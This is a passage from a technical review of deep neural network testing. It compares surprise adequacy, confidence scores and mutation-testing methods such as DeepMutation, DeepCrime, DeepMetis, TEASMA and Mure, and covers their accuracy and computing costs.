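| IMDB, mixed | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

DSA was ahead of DeepGini on the clothing and film review datasets and behind it on the other two datasets. On the ordinary MNIST, clothing and CIFAR-10 sets, no method beat random choice by more than 0.2 points. The differences between DSA and the confidence scores were not statistically significant, whereas the gap in finding errors was clear. Someone who plans to retrain therefore loses little by using surprise, but Weiss and Tonella's results give no strong reason to prefer it.

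Ma and colleagues retrained networks in rounds, starting with 10,000 images and adding 5,000 at a time. Choosing images by surprise or uncertainty improved accuracy faster than choosing them by neuron coverage, which was about as good as random choice. The most effective methods ranked images by dropout votes or variance and used the top probability to break ties. This combination slightly increased the accuracy gains on five of the eight networks.

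### Beyond small image classifiers

Most of these comparisons use networks that are very small by current standards. Ma and colleagues' largest network has 1,674 neurons, counting each feature map as one neuron, and *RAID* uses one network with 320 neurons and another with 2,208. The test data is also fairly simple. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, object that although test selection methods had shown promising results, researchers had evaluated them only under simple scenarios.

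A confidence ranking would do badly on a test set with many confident errors and many low-confidence correct answers. It does so well on ordinary test sets because they contain relatively few of either. A change in the mix of classes can make stable errors common, and it helped make them common in Kalita and Singh's retinal scans.

Industrial experience is limited. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reviews research on testing together with practitioners at Axis Communications, a maker of network cameras. One team at Axis compared surprise adequacy with several other measures and chose one of the others. This is weak evidence, since a company may choose a measure for convenience as much as for accuracy, but it is consistent with the results on small classifiers.

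Results are similar for language models on classification tasks. Output uncertainty was also a good guide to failures in the code models that Asgari and colleagues studied. Models that write free text don't have a short list of classes, so neither DeepGini nor DSA applies directly to a whole answer. The nearest equivalents are the entropy of the output probabilities and the agreement between answers from repeated runs. Among the very confident answers in *The Alignment Paradox*, entropy was a better sign of error than agreement.

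## Judging and extending a test set: mutation score and surprise coverage compared

A network may classify 99% of its test images correctly because it is very good or because the images are very easy. Mutation testing began as a way to resolve the same uncertainty for ordinary programs. Testers create mutants, which are copies of the program with a small planted fault, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. They then rerun the tests that the original program passed. The test set kills a mutant if at least one test now fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. A test set that misses many planted faults would probably miss real ones too.

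The label change rate is the fraction of a neural network's mutants that change one image's label, whereas killing concerns a single mutant, which any image in the test set may expose. Suppose an image changes label in only one of 50 mutants. Its label change rate is 0.02, so a detector would classify it as safe. But if no other image exposes that mutant, the test set needs this image to kill it.

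### DeepMutation's score

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the mutation score to classifiers. Pre-training mutants are made by altering the training data or code, so each requires a new training run. Post-training mutants are made by altering the weights, neurons or layers of the finished network. An image can kill a mutant only if the original network classifies it correctly and the mutant doesn't.

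The traditional score doesn't work well here, because a large test set nearly always contains some image that a given mutant gets wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore count pairs of mutants and classes:

$$\mathrm{MS}(T) = \frac{\sum_{m \in M} |\mathrm{KilledClasses}(T, m)|}{|M| \times |C|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of mutants, $C$ is the set of classes, and $\mathrm{KilledClasses}(T,m)$ is the set of classes with at least one image in test set $T$ that kills $m$.

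Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), in *TEASMA*, give an example with two mutants and four digits, all of which the original network classifies correctly:

| Digit | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| another 3 | Right | Wrong |
| 7 | Right | Wrong |

The traditional score is 2/2 = 1, because both mutants make at least one error. For DeepMutation's score, mutant 1 fails on two classes (3 and 5) and mutant 2 on three (3, 5 and 7), which gives 5 out of 2 × 10 mutant-class pairs, or 0.25. A third version averages the images' label change rates and gives 0.75. The three formulas can therefore lead to very different judgements of the same test set.

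Ma and colleagues tested their score by comparing balanced test sets with sets that drew about 80% of their images from one class. The balanced sets scored higher every time. That result nearly follows from the formula, since an unbalanced set of 1,000 images has only about 22 images from each of the other nine classes.

The result for the CIFAR-10 network is more informative. With mutants made by altering data and code, 1,000 test images got a higher mutation score than 5,000 training images. The network was 97.1% accurate on its training images but 78.3% accurate on the test images, so it had probably memorised much of the training data. Mutations changed its correct answers more easily on new images.

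Testers can also break the score down by class, with a maximum of 10% for each of ten classes. For one of the MNIST networks, the zeros scored 1.59% and the nines 8.41%. A tester can't tell from the low score for zeros whether the test set needs harder zeros or the network recognises zeros so reliably that small mutations make no difference.

### Killing by statistical test

Because training is random, a pre-training mutant would differ somewhat from the original even without the mutation. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, therefore argue that one changed answer is not enough to kill a mutant. They train the original and the mutant many times, compare the accuracies, and require a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05) with a non-negligible effect size.

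Their results cast doubt on some of DeepMutation's kills. They made 23,760 mutants with 20 operators, and most operators that alter the training data had no reliable effect unless they changed at least 25% of it. Ma and colleagues had changed 1%, so many of the images that killed their pre-training mutants may have done so only because training is random. The post-training mutants don't have this problem, because they start from the same trained weights as the original model.

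A fixed limit on the loss of accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. When Jahangirova and Tonella inverted neurons in one MNIST network, accuracy fell by more than 1% in 84% of the runs but by more than 5% in only 36%. With a 5% limit, the verdict would depend on which run the tester looked at.

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) combined this statistical definition with more realistic faults. Its 35 mutation operators are derived from three studies of faults that developers had reported or described in interviews, excluding those that crash the program. The tool implements 24 of the operators, including ones that mislabel training images, remove part of the data, slow down learning or choose an unsuitable loss function.

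DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant 20 times each. A test set kills the mutant if the difference between the two groups of accuracies has a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5. The effect size is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group.

Suppose 20 runs of the original average 99.0% accuracy and 20 runs of the mutant average 98.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points in both groups. The effect size is 1 and the p-value is about 0.003, so the mutant is killed, although it misclassifies only ten more images in 10,000. If the mutant averages 98.95%, the effect size is exactly 0.5, but the p-value is about 0.12 and the mutant survives. With 20 runs per group, a difference is significant only if the effect size is at least about 0.64, so the 0.5 threshold never changes the outcome. A killed mutant is one whose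 accuracy reliably changed, even if the change was very small.

DeepCrime's mutation score compares the test set with the training set. Suppose the training set kills every mutant that lost more than 5% of its training data, but the test set kills only those that lost at least 25%. DeepCrime considers losses of up to 99%, so the test set's score for this operator is $(0.99-0.25)/(0.99-0.05) \approx 0.79$. The overall score is the average over operators. If the training set can't kill a mutant, Humbatova and colleagues treat it as probably equivalent to the original and leave it out.

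### Searching for inputs that kill the survivors

A surviving mutant shows where a test set is weak, and a tester can look for new images that expose the mutant. *DeepMetis* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) automates this search. It represents each handwritten digit as a set of curves and moves their control points, which keeps the strokes smooth and makes the results look more natural than changing individual pixels would.

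The search keeps the most promising digits from each round and alters them again. It rates a digit by running it through several trained copies of the surviving mutant and adding up their scores. A copy that still answers correctly scores the probability of the right class minus the highest probability of any other class, and a copy that answers wrongly scores −1. For example, if one copy classifies a 4 correctly, with probabilities of 0.7 for "4" and 0.2 for "9", and another misclassifies it, the total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The search tries to minimise this total, and a second rating favours digits that differ from those already found.

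DeepMetis keeps a digit only if at least one original network classifies it correctly and at least one mutant doesn't. The digits it keeps are therefore corner cases in the sense that a fault in training would be enough to cause a misclassification, though the original network may classify them correctly.

Riccio and colleagues tried DeepMetis on MNIST and on a network that estimates where a person is looking from a computer-generated picture of an eye. The full test sets were already too good for the experiment, with mutation scores of 100% and 92.5%. The researchers weakened the MNIST set by keeping only the 4,813 digits that the network classified with a confidence of 1. This set was so easy that a network trained without 90% of its data could pass. They then compared DeepMetis with two existing tools. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs on either side of a change in behaviour,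 and DLFuzz alters pixels to cause errors and activate more neurons. The table gives averages over the surviving mutants:

| Test set | Digits, killing rate | Digits, images added | Gaze, killing rate | Gaze, images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened set | 2% | – | 29% | – |
| With DeepMetis | 89% | 19 | 68% | 517 |
| With DeepJanus | 61% | 8 | 33% | 76 |
| With DLFuzz | 85% | 91 | – | – |

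DeepMetis was clearly better than DeepJanus. Its lead over DLFuzz in killing digit mutants was small and statistically significant for only two of the 12 mutants. But it needed about a fifth as many new images as DLFuzz, which matters if a person has to label them. For the gaze network, guiding the search with only one copy of each mutant instead of several lowered the killing rate from 68% to 40%.

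Riccio and colleagues also checked whether the new images could expose faults that the search hadn't targeted. They left out one mutant at a time and added the images found for mutants from other operators to the test set. The enlarged sets killed the left-out mutant in 82% of runs overall, about 90% for digits and 71% for gaze. This is encouraging, but the gaze sets had grown from 4,000 images to more than 8,000, and the experiment had no control group with the same number of ordinary images. The experiment also began with artificially weak test sets, so it shows that DeepMetis can repair a bad test set, which is easier than improving a good one.

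### Inputs on which networks disagree

DeepXplore, a tool from 2017, needs no mutants because it compares several networks trained separately for the same task. It starts from an image on which they agree and repeatedly alters it to change one network's answer but not the others'. The search also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. If two networks disagree about a digit, at least one of them must be wrong, so the search can find errors without a label, but it misses errors that all the networks share.

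In *Improving Testing of Deep-learning Systems*, Deokuliar, Sangwan and colleagues (2023) used DeepMutation's score to judge images from DeepXplore. They started from 500 MNIST digits and allowed changes in lighting and two ways of covering parts of the image. After removing images that a person couldn't recognise, they added between 78 and 105 images to test sets of 1,000, depending on the network. The average mutation score rose by about 6%.

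The rise is weak evidence that these images are especially useful. Adding images to a test set can't lower its score on the same mutants, and there was no comparison with adding the same number of ordinary digits.

The choice of images also makes the result hard to interpret. Deokuliar and colleagues added images that the network under test had misclassified, but they say that mutation testing uses only images that the original network classifies correctly. Perhaps the added images helped because the experiment retrained the networks on different subsets of 5,000 digits, and some of the new networks classified those images correctly.

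### Surprise coverage

For $n$ buckets $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ between a lower and an upper limit of surprise, the surprise coverage of a test set $T$ is

$$\mathrm{SC}(T) = \frac{|\{b_i : \text{some } t \in T \text{ has } \mathrm{SA}(t) \in b_i\}|}{n}$$

Suppose surprise values from 0 to 2 are divided into four buckets. A test set with surprise values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0 reaches the first two buckets, so its coverage is 50%. The 3.0 doesn't count because it is above the upper limit. Adding an image with a surprise of 1.2 raises coverage to 75%, whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

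Surprise coverage is called LSC when it uses LSA and DSC when it uses DSA. Neither needs mutants or test labels. Mutation scores don't strictly need labels either, because a tester can count any disagreement between a mutant and the original model as a kill. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues do this for unlabelled test sets.

An input that raises one measure may not raise the other. If a 4 that looks like a 9 and a 3 that looks like an 8 have the same DSA, the second adds nothing to surprise coverage, but it can still raise DeepMutation's score by killing a different class. A clear but unusual digit may raise surprise coverage by falling in a new bucket of DSA values, without killing any mutant.

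Jahangirova and Tonella compared mutation score with surprise coverage and with neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test set activates. They divided the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images into "easy" and "difficult" sets of equal size. The difficult sets contained images that the network misclassified or classified correctly with low confidence. Riccio and colleagues, whose team includes Jahangirova and Tonella, report that surprise adequacy correlated well with mutation score, but that mutation score was better at separating weak test sets from strong ones.

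This test probably favours mutation, because mutants most easily change the labels of images near a decision boundary, where confidence is usually low. Surprise coverage might have done better if "strong" had meant "varied". A fairer comparison would measure strength independently of both confidence and mutation, for example by the faults a test set reveals.

### Predicting the share of faults

TEASMA comes closer to such a comparison. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues asked whether a score computed before labelling could predict a test set's fault detection rate, the share of a network's faults that the test set reveals.

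A hundred misclassified images may all have the same cause, so the researchers grouped misclassified training images with similar visual features and counted each group as one fault. A test set reveals a fault if it contains at least one image from that group. The number of faults ranged from 191 for a CIFAR-10 network to 3,118 for an ImageNet network.

The method then has three steps:

1. It draws subsets of many sizes from the training images, 300 of each size, and computes the score and the fault detection rate of each.
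2. It fits a curve or a regression tree (a set of ranges, each with its own predicted value) that predicts the rate from the score.
3. It computes the score of a new test set and reads off the predicted rate.

The researchers did this for eight combinations of network and dataset with DeepMutation's score, DSC, LSC and input distribution coverage (IDC). IDC ignores the network and measures how many combinations of image features a test set contains. The mutants came from DeepMutation++, which alters trained networks, and surprise coverage used 1,000 buckets and the last hidden layer. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) of the predictions on test images, where 0.10 means ten percentage points:

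| Dataset and network | Mutation score | DSC | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, eight-layer network | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Clothing, LeNet-4 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| House numbers, LeNet-5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| House numbers, VGG16 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet152 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

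Mutation score had the lowest error in six cases, and DSC had the lowest in the other two, clothing and CIFAR-100. IDC was never best, although it came within 0.01 of mutation score on one of the house number networks. Mutation score's advantage over DSC was large on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and house numbers but nearly disappeared on the two datasets with the most classes, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. LSC did so badly that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues left it out of this final comparison. On two networks, its predictions were several times too low.

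The formula for the mutation score strongly affected its correlation with the fault detection rate. On the training subsets, DeepMutation's score had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with that rate for every network. The traditional score had correlations between 0.45 and 0.92, and the average label change rate stayed below 0.1.

Subset size could explain much of those near-perfect correlations. A larger subset contains more faults, kills more classes and reaches more buckets, so any score that grows with the number of images will correlate strongly with the fault detection rate. The average label change rate doesn't grow in this way, which is probably why its correlation was so low. Size can't explain why mutation predicted better than DSC, since both used the same test subsets. TEASMA's comparison has no baseline that uses only the number of images. Comparing subsets of equal size would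 help show how much of the correlation comes from size.

A tester also can't interpret the raw scores without TEASMA's fitted curve. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of about 0.8 for the clothing network but only 0.2 for the larger house number network. Aiming for 100% surprise coverage would be wasteful, because on the larger house number network and on CIFAR-100, subsets that revealed nearly all the faults had a DSC below 0.4.

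The definition of a fault limits what this experiment can show about corner cases. Each misclassified test image goes to the nearest group of misclassified training images, so an entirely new kind of error can't count as a new fault. Surprise coverage should be best at finding such errors. TEASMA also assumes that test and training images have similar distributions. Its results support using mutation to judge ordinary test sets, but they provide little evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

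### Do mutants have to resemble real faults?

Humbatova and colleagues object that the changes DeepMutation++ makes are unlikely to happen in practice. Developers mislabel data and choose bad settings, but they don't accidentally invert 1% of a trained network's neurons. If mutation testing works because planted faults resemble real ones, a test set that kills these mutants may still miss real faults.

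Ma and colleagues anticipated this objection in *DeepMutation*, writing that their operators are meant to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human mistakes directly. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues add that some faults in a network don't come from human mistakes, and that a mutation score is useful if it predicts fault detection. Their fitted curves allow for mutants that are easier or harder to expose than real faults.

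This reply works for judging a test set, because mutants can be useful for that without resembling real faults. But it depends on a demonstrated link between score and faults, and the missing baseline for size leaves the strength of that link uncertain. The reply also doesn't extend to every use of mutants. DeepMetis searches for images that expose one particular mutant, in the hope that they would also expose a similar real fault. If no real fault resembles the mutant, the tester may label hundreds of images for little benefit.

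*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) raises a more basic problem, arguing that neither of the two hypotheses behind classical mutation testing carries over straightforwardly to machine learning. The first is that competent programmers write almost correct programs, and the second is that tests which catch small faults also catch larger ones. A programmer writes the training code, but the training process determines the weights, so it is unclear what an "almost correct" network would be or who introduced its faults.

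The experimental evidence for realistic mutants is mixed. Humbatova and colleagues removed all images with a confidence below 1 from their classification test sets and measured how far the mutation score fell. DeepCrime's score was much more sensitive to the removal than DeepMutation++'s. But they scored DeepMutation++ by the average label change rate, the formula that later did worst in TEASMA, so part of DeepCrime's advantage may come from the formula rather than the realism of its faults.

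Retraining doesn't guarantee realism either. In the TensorMutation comparison, mutants retrained from faulty code or data resembled real programming faults only slightly more than random weight changes did. Kim and colleagues also object in *MuFF* that existing tools alter trained weights without checking how easily a test set can kill the resulting mutants, and so produce many of little use.

### Recent work on coverage

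Researchers continue to study coverage but still dispute its connection to errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers and lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing among the open challenges. Newer forms of surprise coverage estimate how many directions activation traces vary in locally, instead of measuring the distance between them.

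Another recent measure, neural coverage (NLC), measures how much neurons' outputs vary, and how they vary together, instead of using buckets. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this is a problem because adding tests can lower the variance. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set.

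NLC's developers avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42%. Surprise coverage measures the share of buckets that the tests fill. If the buckets are fixed, a new test can't lower the score, the order doesn't matter, and the maximum is always 100%.

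Kim and colleagues also criticise the common practice of validating a coverage measure by checking that a set of adversarial images scores higher than an ordinary test set. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties. A thousand adversarial images might all cause errors and still have surprise values in the same few buckets. Their surprise coverage would then correctly be low, because they would leave most of the network's ordinary behaviour untested. A tester who mainly wants to find errors should therefore not choose images by coverage alone. The poor results of coverage-based rankings on ordinary MNIST images fit this conclusion.

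## What each method costs to compute

Ouyang and colleagues called DSA's computing time acceptable compared with that of its rivals but gave no timings. Other papers contain enough figures to check the claim. The natural unit of computation is the forward pass, which is one run of one input through one network. Every method needs at least one pass, because the network has to make its prediction anyway. That pass also produces the output probabilities, so the top probability and DeepGini require almost no extra computation.

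### Cost formulas

In the table, $m$ is the number of inputs to score, $f$ is the time for one pass, $T$ is the number of training inputs and $d$ is the time to compare two activation traces. For mutation, $N$ is the number of stored mutants, $g$ is the time to make one, and $n$ is the average number of mutants needed per input.

| Method | Preparation | Scoring $m$ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, DeepGini | None | $mf$ |
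| DSA | $Tf$ | $m(f + Td)$ |
| Repeated runs, $r$ per input | None | $mrf$ |
| Label change rate | $Ng$ | $m(n+1)f$ |
| Combined hypothesis tests | Underlying scores for the calibration set | Underlying scores for $m$ inputs |

With ten equally large classes, DSA makes nine tenths of its comparisons while searching for the nearest trace of another class. The result of that search depends only on the training image where it starts, so engineers could compute it for every training image in advance. This would reduce the total computation only for a system that scores tens of thousands of inputs. It wouldn't work for the variant of DSA that measures both distances from the new input. The variant with class centres needs far less computation than either of these versions, since it measures only one distance per class.

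MDSA also does not compare each input with individual training images. For a trace of 128 numbers, it takes about 16,000 multiplications per input, while DSA on MNIST takes about 7.7 million.

Among the methods that run the network repeatedly, feature squeezing with three squeezers takes four passes, plus the time to alter the image. Feinman and colleagues' detector takes 50 passes and a density estimate that requires about as much computation as LSA.

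Wang and colleagues give the computation for mutation as $n(g+f)$ per input if the detector makes new mutants each time, and $mnf + ng$ in total if it stores them. The second formula assumes that the average number of mutants is enough for every input. Some inputs need many more, so the table uses a larger number $N$ for the preparation.

Multiple testing, in the statistical sense, adds very little computation beyond what the scores require. One pass produces the traces for all layers, so DSA in five layers takes one pass and five sets of comparisons. Each p-value takes one lookup of the score in a sorted list of calibration scores, and a correction such as Benjamini-Hochberg then sorts the five p-values.

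### Ten thousand digits

Weiss and colleagues timed surprise adequacy on the 10,000 MNIST test images, compared with all 60,000 training images. They left out the preparation, and ran each version once on each machine:

| Score and code | Laptop | Desktop PC |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, original code | 4 min 44 s | 2 min 12 s |
| DSA, faster code, one thread | 24 s | 25 s |
| DSA, faster code, parallel | 13 s | 4 s |
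| LSA, original code | 10 s | 12 s |
| LSA, faster code | 4 s | 12 s |

The faster code gives the same scores as the original. It processes whole arrays at once instead of looping over their elements, and gets the prediction and the trace from one pass rather than two. The parallel version also handles several batches of images at the same time. On the desktop PC, this made DSA 33 times faster than the original and three times faster than LSA.

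Wang and colleagues measured the parts of their mutation detector separately. The last two columns below follow from their MNIST figures:

| Operator | One pass | Making one mutant | Mutants per image | Time per image | Making 500 mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation inverse | 0.7 ms | 6.191 s | 69 | 48 ms | 52 min |
| Gaussian fuzzing | 0.3 ms | 1.398 s | 91 | 27 ms | 12 min |
| Weight shuffling | 0.3 ms | 7.657 s | 108 | 32 ms | 64 min |
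| Neuron switch | 0.5 ms | 6.336 s | 173 | 87 ms | 53 min |

On the laptop, DSA took about 28 ms per image with the original code and 2.4 ms with the faster single-threaded code. Activation inverse takes about 20 times as long as the faster DSA code but less than twice as long as the original. Gaussian fuzzing takes about as long as the original DSA code. When Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2021, whether DSA was much faster than mutation depended largely on which DSA code was used.

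Making the mutants takes longer than using them. For activation inverse, preparation takes 52 minutes, and the passes for all 10,000 digits then take about 8 minutes. DSA's preparation is one pass for each training image, which takes 18 to 42 seconds at the speeds in the table. If new mutants were made for each digit instead of stored, a single digit would take about 7 minutes and the full test set 49 days. The time to make a mutant is given only for mutants that pass the accuracy check. Wang and colleagues note that an arbitrary mutant takes much less time to make, so the check and the rejected mutants probably account for most of the time.

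The 48 ms figure is also probably too low for ordinary use. A digit whose label never changes needs 320 mutants, or 224 ms, by the formula for the sequential test, though the program probably didn't follow that formula exactly. If most of the 10,000 digits needed 320 mutants, the passes alone would take about 37 minutes. For a digit close to the threshold, the test could use up a store of 500 mutants without reaching a decision.

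Methods that run the network repeatedly vary widely in computing time. At 0.3 to 0.7 ms per pass, feature squeezing with three squeezers would take 1.2 to 2.8 ms per digit, not counting the squeezers themselves, and 50 runs with dropout would take 15 to 35 ms. Ouyang and colleagues cited these two methods for their claim. With the faster code, DSA takes clearly less time than dropout and roughly the same time as squeezing. With the original code, it takes at least ten times as long as squeezing.

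These differences can determine whether a method is usable as a run-time monitor. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 33 ms to process each one. The faster DSA code runs well within that limit, but activation inverse is too slow even at 48 ms unless several mutants run in parallel. Wang and colleagues point out that their method is easy to run in parallel, but DSA is also easy to run in parallel.

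### How far to trust the timings

The DSA and mutation figures come from different machines and different networks, so a twofold gap means little. The mutation figures also look inconsistent. All four operators leave the network's architecture unchanged, so their mutants do the same amount of arithmetic, yet the time per pass varies from 0.3 to 0.7 ms. With activation inverse, a pass through GoogLeNet took 0.3 ms, less than half the time for the much smaller LeNet. Much of the measured time was probably software overhead. If activation inverse also took 0.3 ms per pass on MNIST, its time per digit would drop from 48 to 21 ms, below that of the original DSA code.

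Wang and colleagues say that their detector can judge an input within 0.1 seconds when the mutants are stored. By their own figures this doesn't hold for neuron switch on CIFAR-10, which needs an average of 284 mutants at 0.5 ms each, or 142 ms.

Ahmed and Makedonski cite a larger experiment that tested nearly 5,000 DeepMutation mutants of three networks on 10,000 inputs each. The roughly 50 million runs took about three weeks on a high-performance server, or about 36 ms per run. That is at least 50 times the time per pass that Wang and colleagues measured, although the three weeks may include making the mutants.

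### When the training set is very large

DSA gets slower as the training set grows, while the label change rate doesn't use the training set at all. Leaving out the single pass that both need, DSA is slower when

$$Td > nf$$

The faster code took 2.4 ms for 60,000 comparisons, or about 40 nanoseconds each. With $nf = 48$ ms, surprise adequacy becomes slower than the mutation method at about 1.2 million training images, slightly fewer than ImageNet has. With the original code, this happens at about 100,000. If ordinary inputs need 320 mutants, the threshold for the faster code rises to 5.6 million.

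These limits hold only if nothing else changes, but large training sets usually come with large networks. If each pass through the network takes ten times as long, mutation is ten times slower and the limit rises tenfold. Traces that are ten times as long slow each comparison, which lowers the limit again. It is therefore hard to predict which method would be faster on ImageNet without measuring both.

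Storage grows too. At four bytes per number, the traces of 1.28 million images, with 2,048 numbers per image, take up about 10 GB, and 500 mutants of a network with 25 million weights take up about 50 GB.

### Comparing with fewer training images

The simplest way to speed up DSA is to compare each input with only part of the training set. When Weiss and colleagues used a random third of the MNIST training images, the AUROC on adversarial images fell by less than 1%. Running time is proportional to sample size, so 24 seconds would become about 8, and the training set could be three times as large before mutation became faster.

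They also tested a more careful selection that keeps no two traces of the same predicted class within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other. Every trace it drops is within $\varepsilon$ of one it keeps, so the distance from a new input to its nearest trace can grow by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the selection takes time proportional to the square of the training set's size, though engineers run it only once. They also have to find the value of $\varepsilon$ that leaves the number of images they want. The selection did about as well as random sampling on adversarial images and slightly worse on corrupted images, so the extra work doesn't seem worthwhile.

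LSA is a bit more sensitive to sampling, but Weiss and colleagues still found good results with half the training images. Using a tenth of the training images cut the time on a laptop from 4.24 to 0.84 seconds, which is a small saving for a test set of this size. The saving would matter more in an automated search that recalculates surprise thousands of times.

None of these experiments measured how well a reduced training set finds natural errors. Random sampling might even help when an odd training image hides a corner case by having almost the same trace, because a sample of one third would leave out that image two times out of three.

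### PRIMA's running time

PRIMA uses both mutants and altered inputs, so its running time includes both mutation and repeated runs. *CertPri* (2023), which introduces a competing method for ranking test inputs, puts PRIMA's running time at more than 100 times that of confidence methods, with an average improvement of 10%. The ratio is plausible, since a confidence score takes one pass and 100 passes would take 30 to 70 ms per digit at the speeds that Wang and colleagues measured.

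Computing time is probably not a good reason to reject PRIMA for ranking inputs before release. At 70 ms each, 10,000 images take about 12 minutes, and making the mutants might take another hour. If labels cost \$1 each, the computing would add little to the \$500 spent on labelling 500 inputs. The labelled examples that PRIMA needs for training are likely to cost more than the computing.

*CertPri* also says that surprise methods take a lot of computation because they have more parameters to tune. Tuning can take time, since engineers may have to try several layers. But they do it only once for each network, so it adds to the preparation time and not to the time needed for each input.

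### Making fewer mutants

Judging a test set by mutation score often takes much more computation than scoring single inputs, especially if every mutant requires new training. Ahmed and Makedonski cite an earlier experiment in which DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for one small MNIST network, even with a limited set of inputs. DeepCrime trains every mutant 20 times, so leaving out an unhelpful mutant saves 20 training runs.

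Selective mutation leaves out some kinds of mutants before they are trained. It rates mutants by their similarity to real faults and by their resistance. A mutant is highly resistant if few test inputs expose it and those inputs expose few other mutants.

The researchers sorted the settings of DeepCrime's operators into 123 groups, such as "remove between 5 and 15% of the training data". They kept a group if at least a quarter of its mutants reached the median for both properties, which left 51 groups. On a separate collection of faults, using only those groups reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. With five training runs per mutant, this would avoid nearly 14,000 runs.

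The remaining mutants were only slightly better. The share that reached both medians rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, and the medians hardly changed. Selection therefore mainly saves computing time. Ahmed and Makedonski count mutants instead of hours, and the time saved depends on how long the omitted mutants would have taken to train.

### Testing one mutant for a whole group

Testers can also group similar mutants, test one from each group and assume the others would give the same result. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025) grouped mutants by the position and new weights of the altered neuron. On average across eight small networks, this cut testing time by 35.31% and changed DeepMutation's score by 1.96%.

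Lyons and Ghanbari acknowledge that this average makes the method look more accurate than it is, because scores that were too high cancelled out scores that were too low. They also tried grouping similar neurons and mutating each group together, which produces fewer mutants. This cut the time by 69.77% but raised the mutation score by an average of 26.84%, because changing several neurons at once does more damage than changing one and makes the mutants easier to expose.

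*Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing* (Ghanbari and Tavakkol, 2025) reports that grouping mutants by their weights was slower than testing every mutant when mutations affected more than one neuron. The paper's tool, DM#, groups mutants by behaviour instead. It first runs each mutant on a few inputs, usually one per class. It then treats the resulting values of each output as a signal and uses a Fourier transform to describe the signal as a mixture of waves. DM# groups mutants with similar mixtures and runs one mutant from each group on the full test set.

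They compared DM# with three simpler shortcuts on ten networks. The error is the relative difference from the full mutation score:

| Method | What it leaves out | Time saved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM# | Mutants similar to one already tested | 28.38% | 0.72% |
| Random mutants | A random quarter of the mutants | 36.27% | 8.50% |
| Boundary sampling | Test inputs far from the decision boundary | 67.45% | 10.94% |
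| Random inputs | Nearly all test inputs | 63.64% | 82.57% |

DM# is clearly the most accurate, but its lead over random mutants is smaller than the table suggests. Most of the error from random selection came from two networks that classify text. On the eight image networks, random selection's error averaged about 3%, compared with about 0.5% for DM#. Random selection is also much simpler to implement.

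The Fourier transform seems to matter, since grouping mutants by their raw outputs gave about 24 times as much error. The reason isn't obvious, because the distance between two complete Fourier transforms equals the distance between the raw signals, apart from a constant factor. DM# also keeps only the strength of each wave and discards its position, so it uses less information than the raw outputs contain.

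### Reusing shared layers

All these shortcuts can change the mutation score. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) introduced Mure, a tool that speeds up mutation testing without changing the score. If a mutation first affects layer 7, layers 1 to 6 produce the same output as in the original network. Mure runs those layers once, stores the results and starts each such mutant from layer 7.

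If a network has ten layers that each take one unit of time, and 100 mutants have their earliest change in layer 7, running every mutant in full takes 1,000 units per input. Mure runs the six shared layers once and the remaining four layers once per mutant, which takes 406 units and saves 59%. In general, when $k$ mutants share initial layers that take time $P$, running those layers only once saves $(k-1)P$. Ghanbari and colleagues prove that this gives the same results as full testing, although they warn that rounding on graphics processors could cause small differences.

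On seven networks, Mure saved an average of 44.54% of the time, including the work of setting up the shortcut. The saving was 75.57% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 but under 20% for both text networks, which have only a few layers to share. In the same experiment, the two approximate methods saved more:

| Method | Average time saved | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mure | 44.54% | 0% | 0% |
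| DM# | 63.59% | 3.29% | 12.88% |
| Boundary sampling | 88.97% | 4.99% | 19.13% |

DM# saved more than twice as much time here as in Ghanbari and Tavakkol's experiment, but with over four times the error. The newer experiment used no graphics processors. DM# probably also ran with different settings, because it saved 88.91% of the time on one network, while its default settings aim to leave out at most 56% of the mutants.

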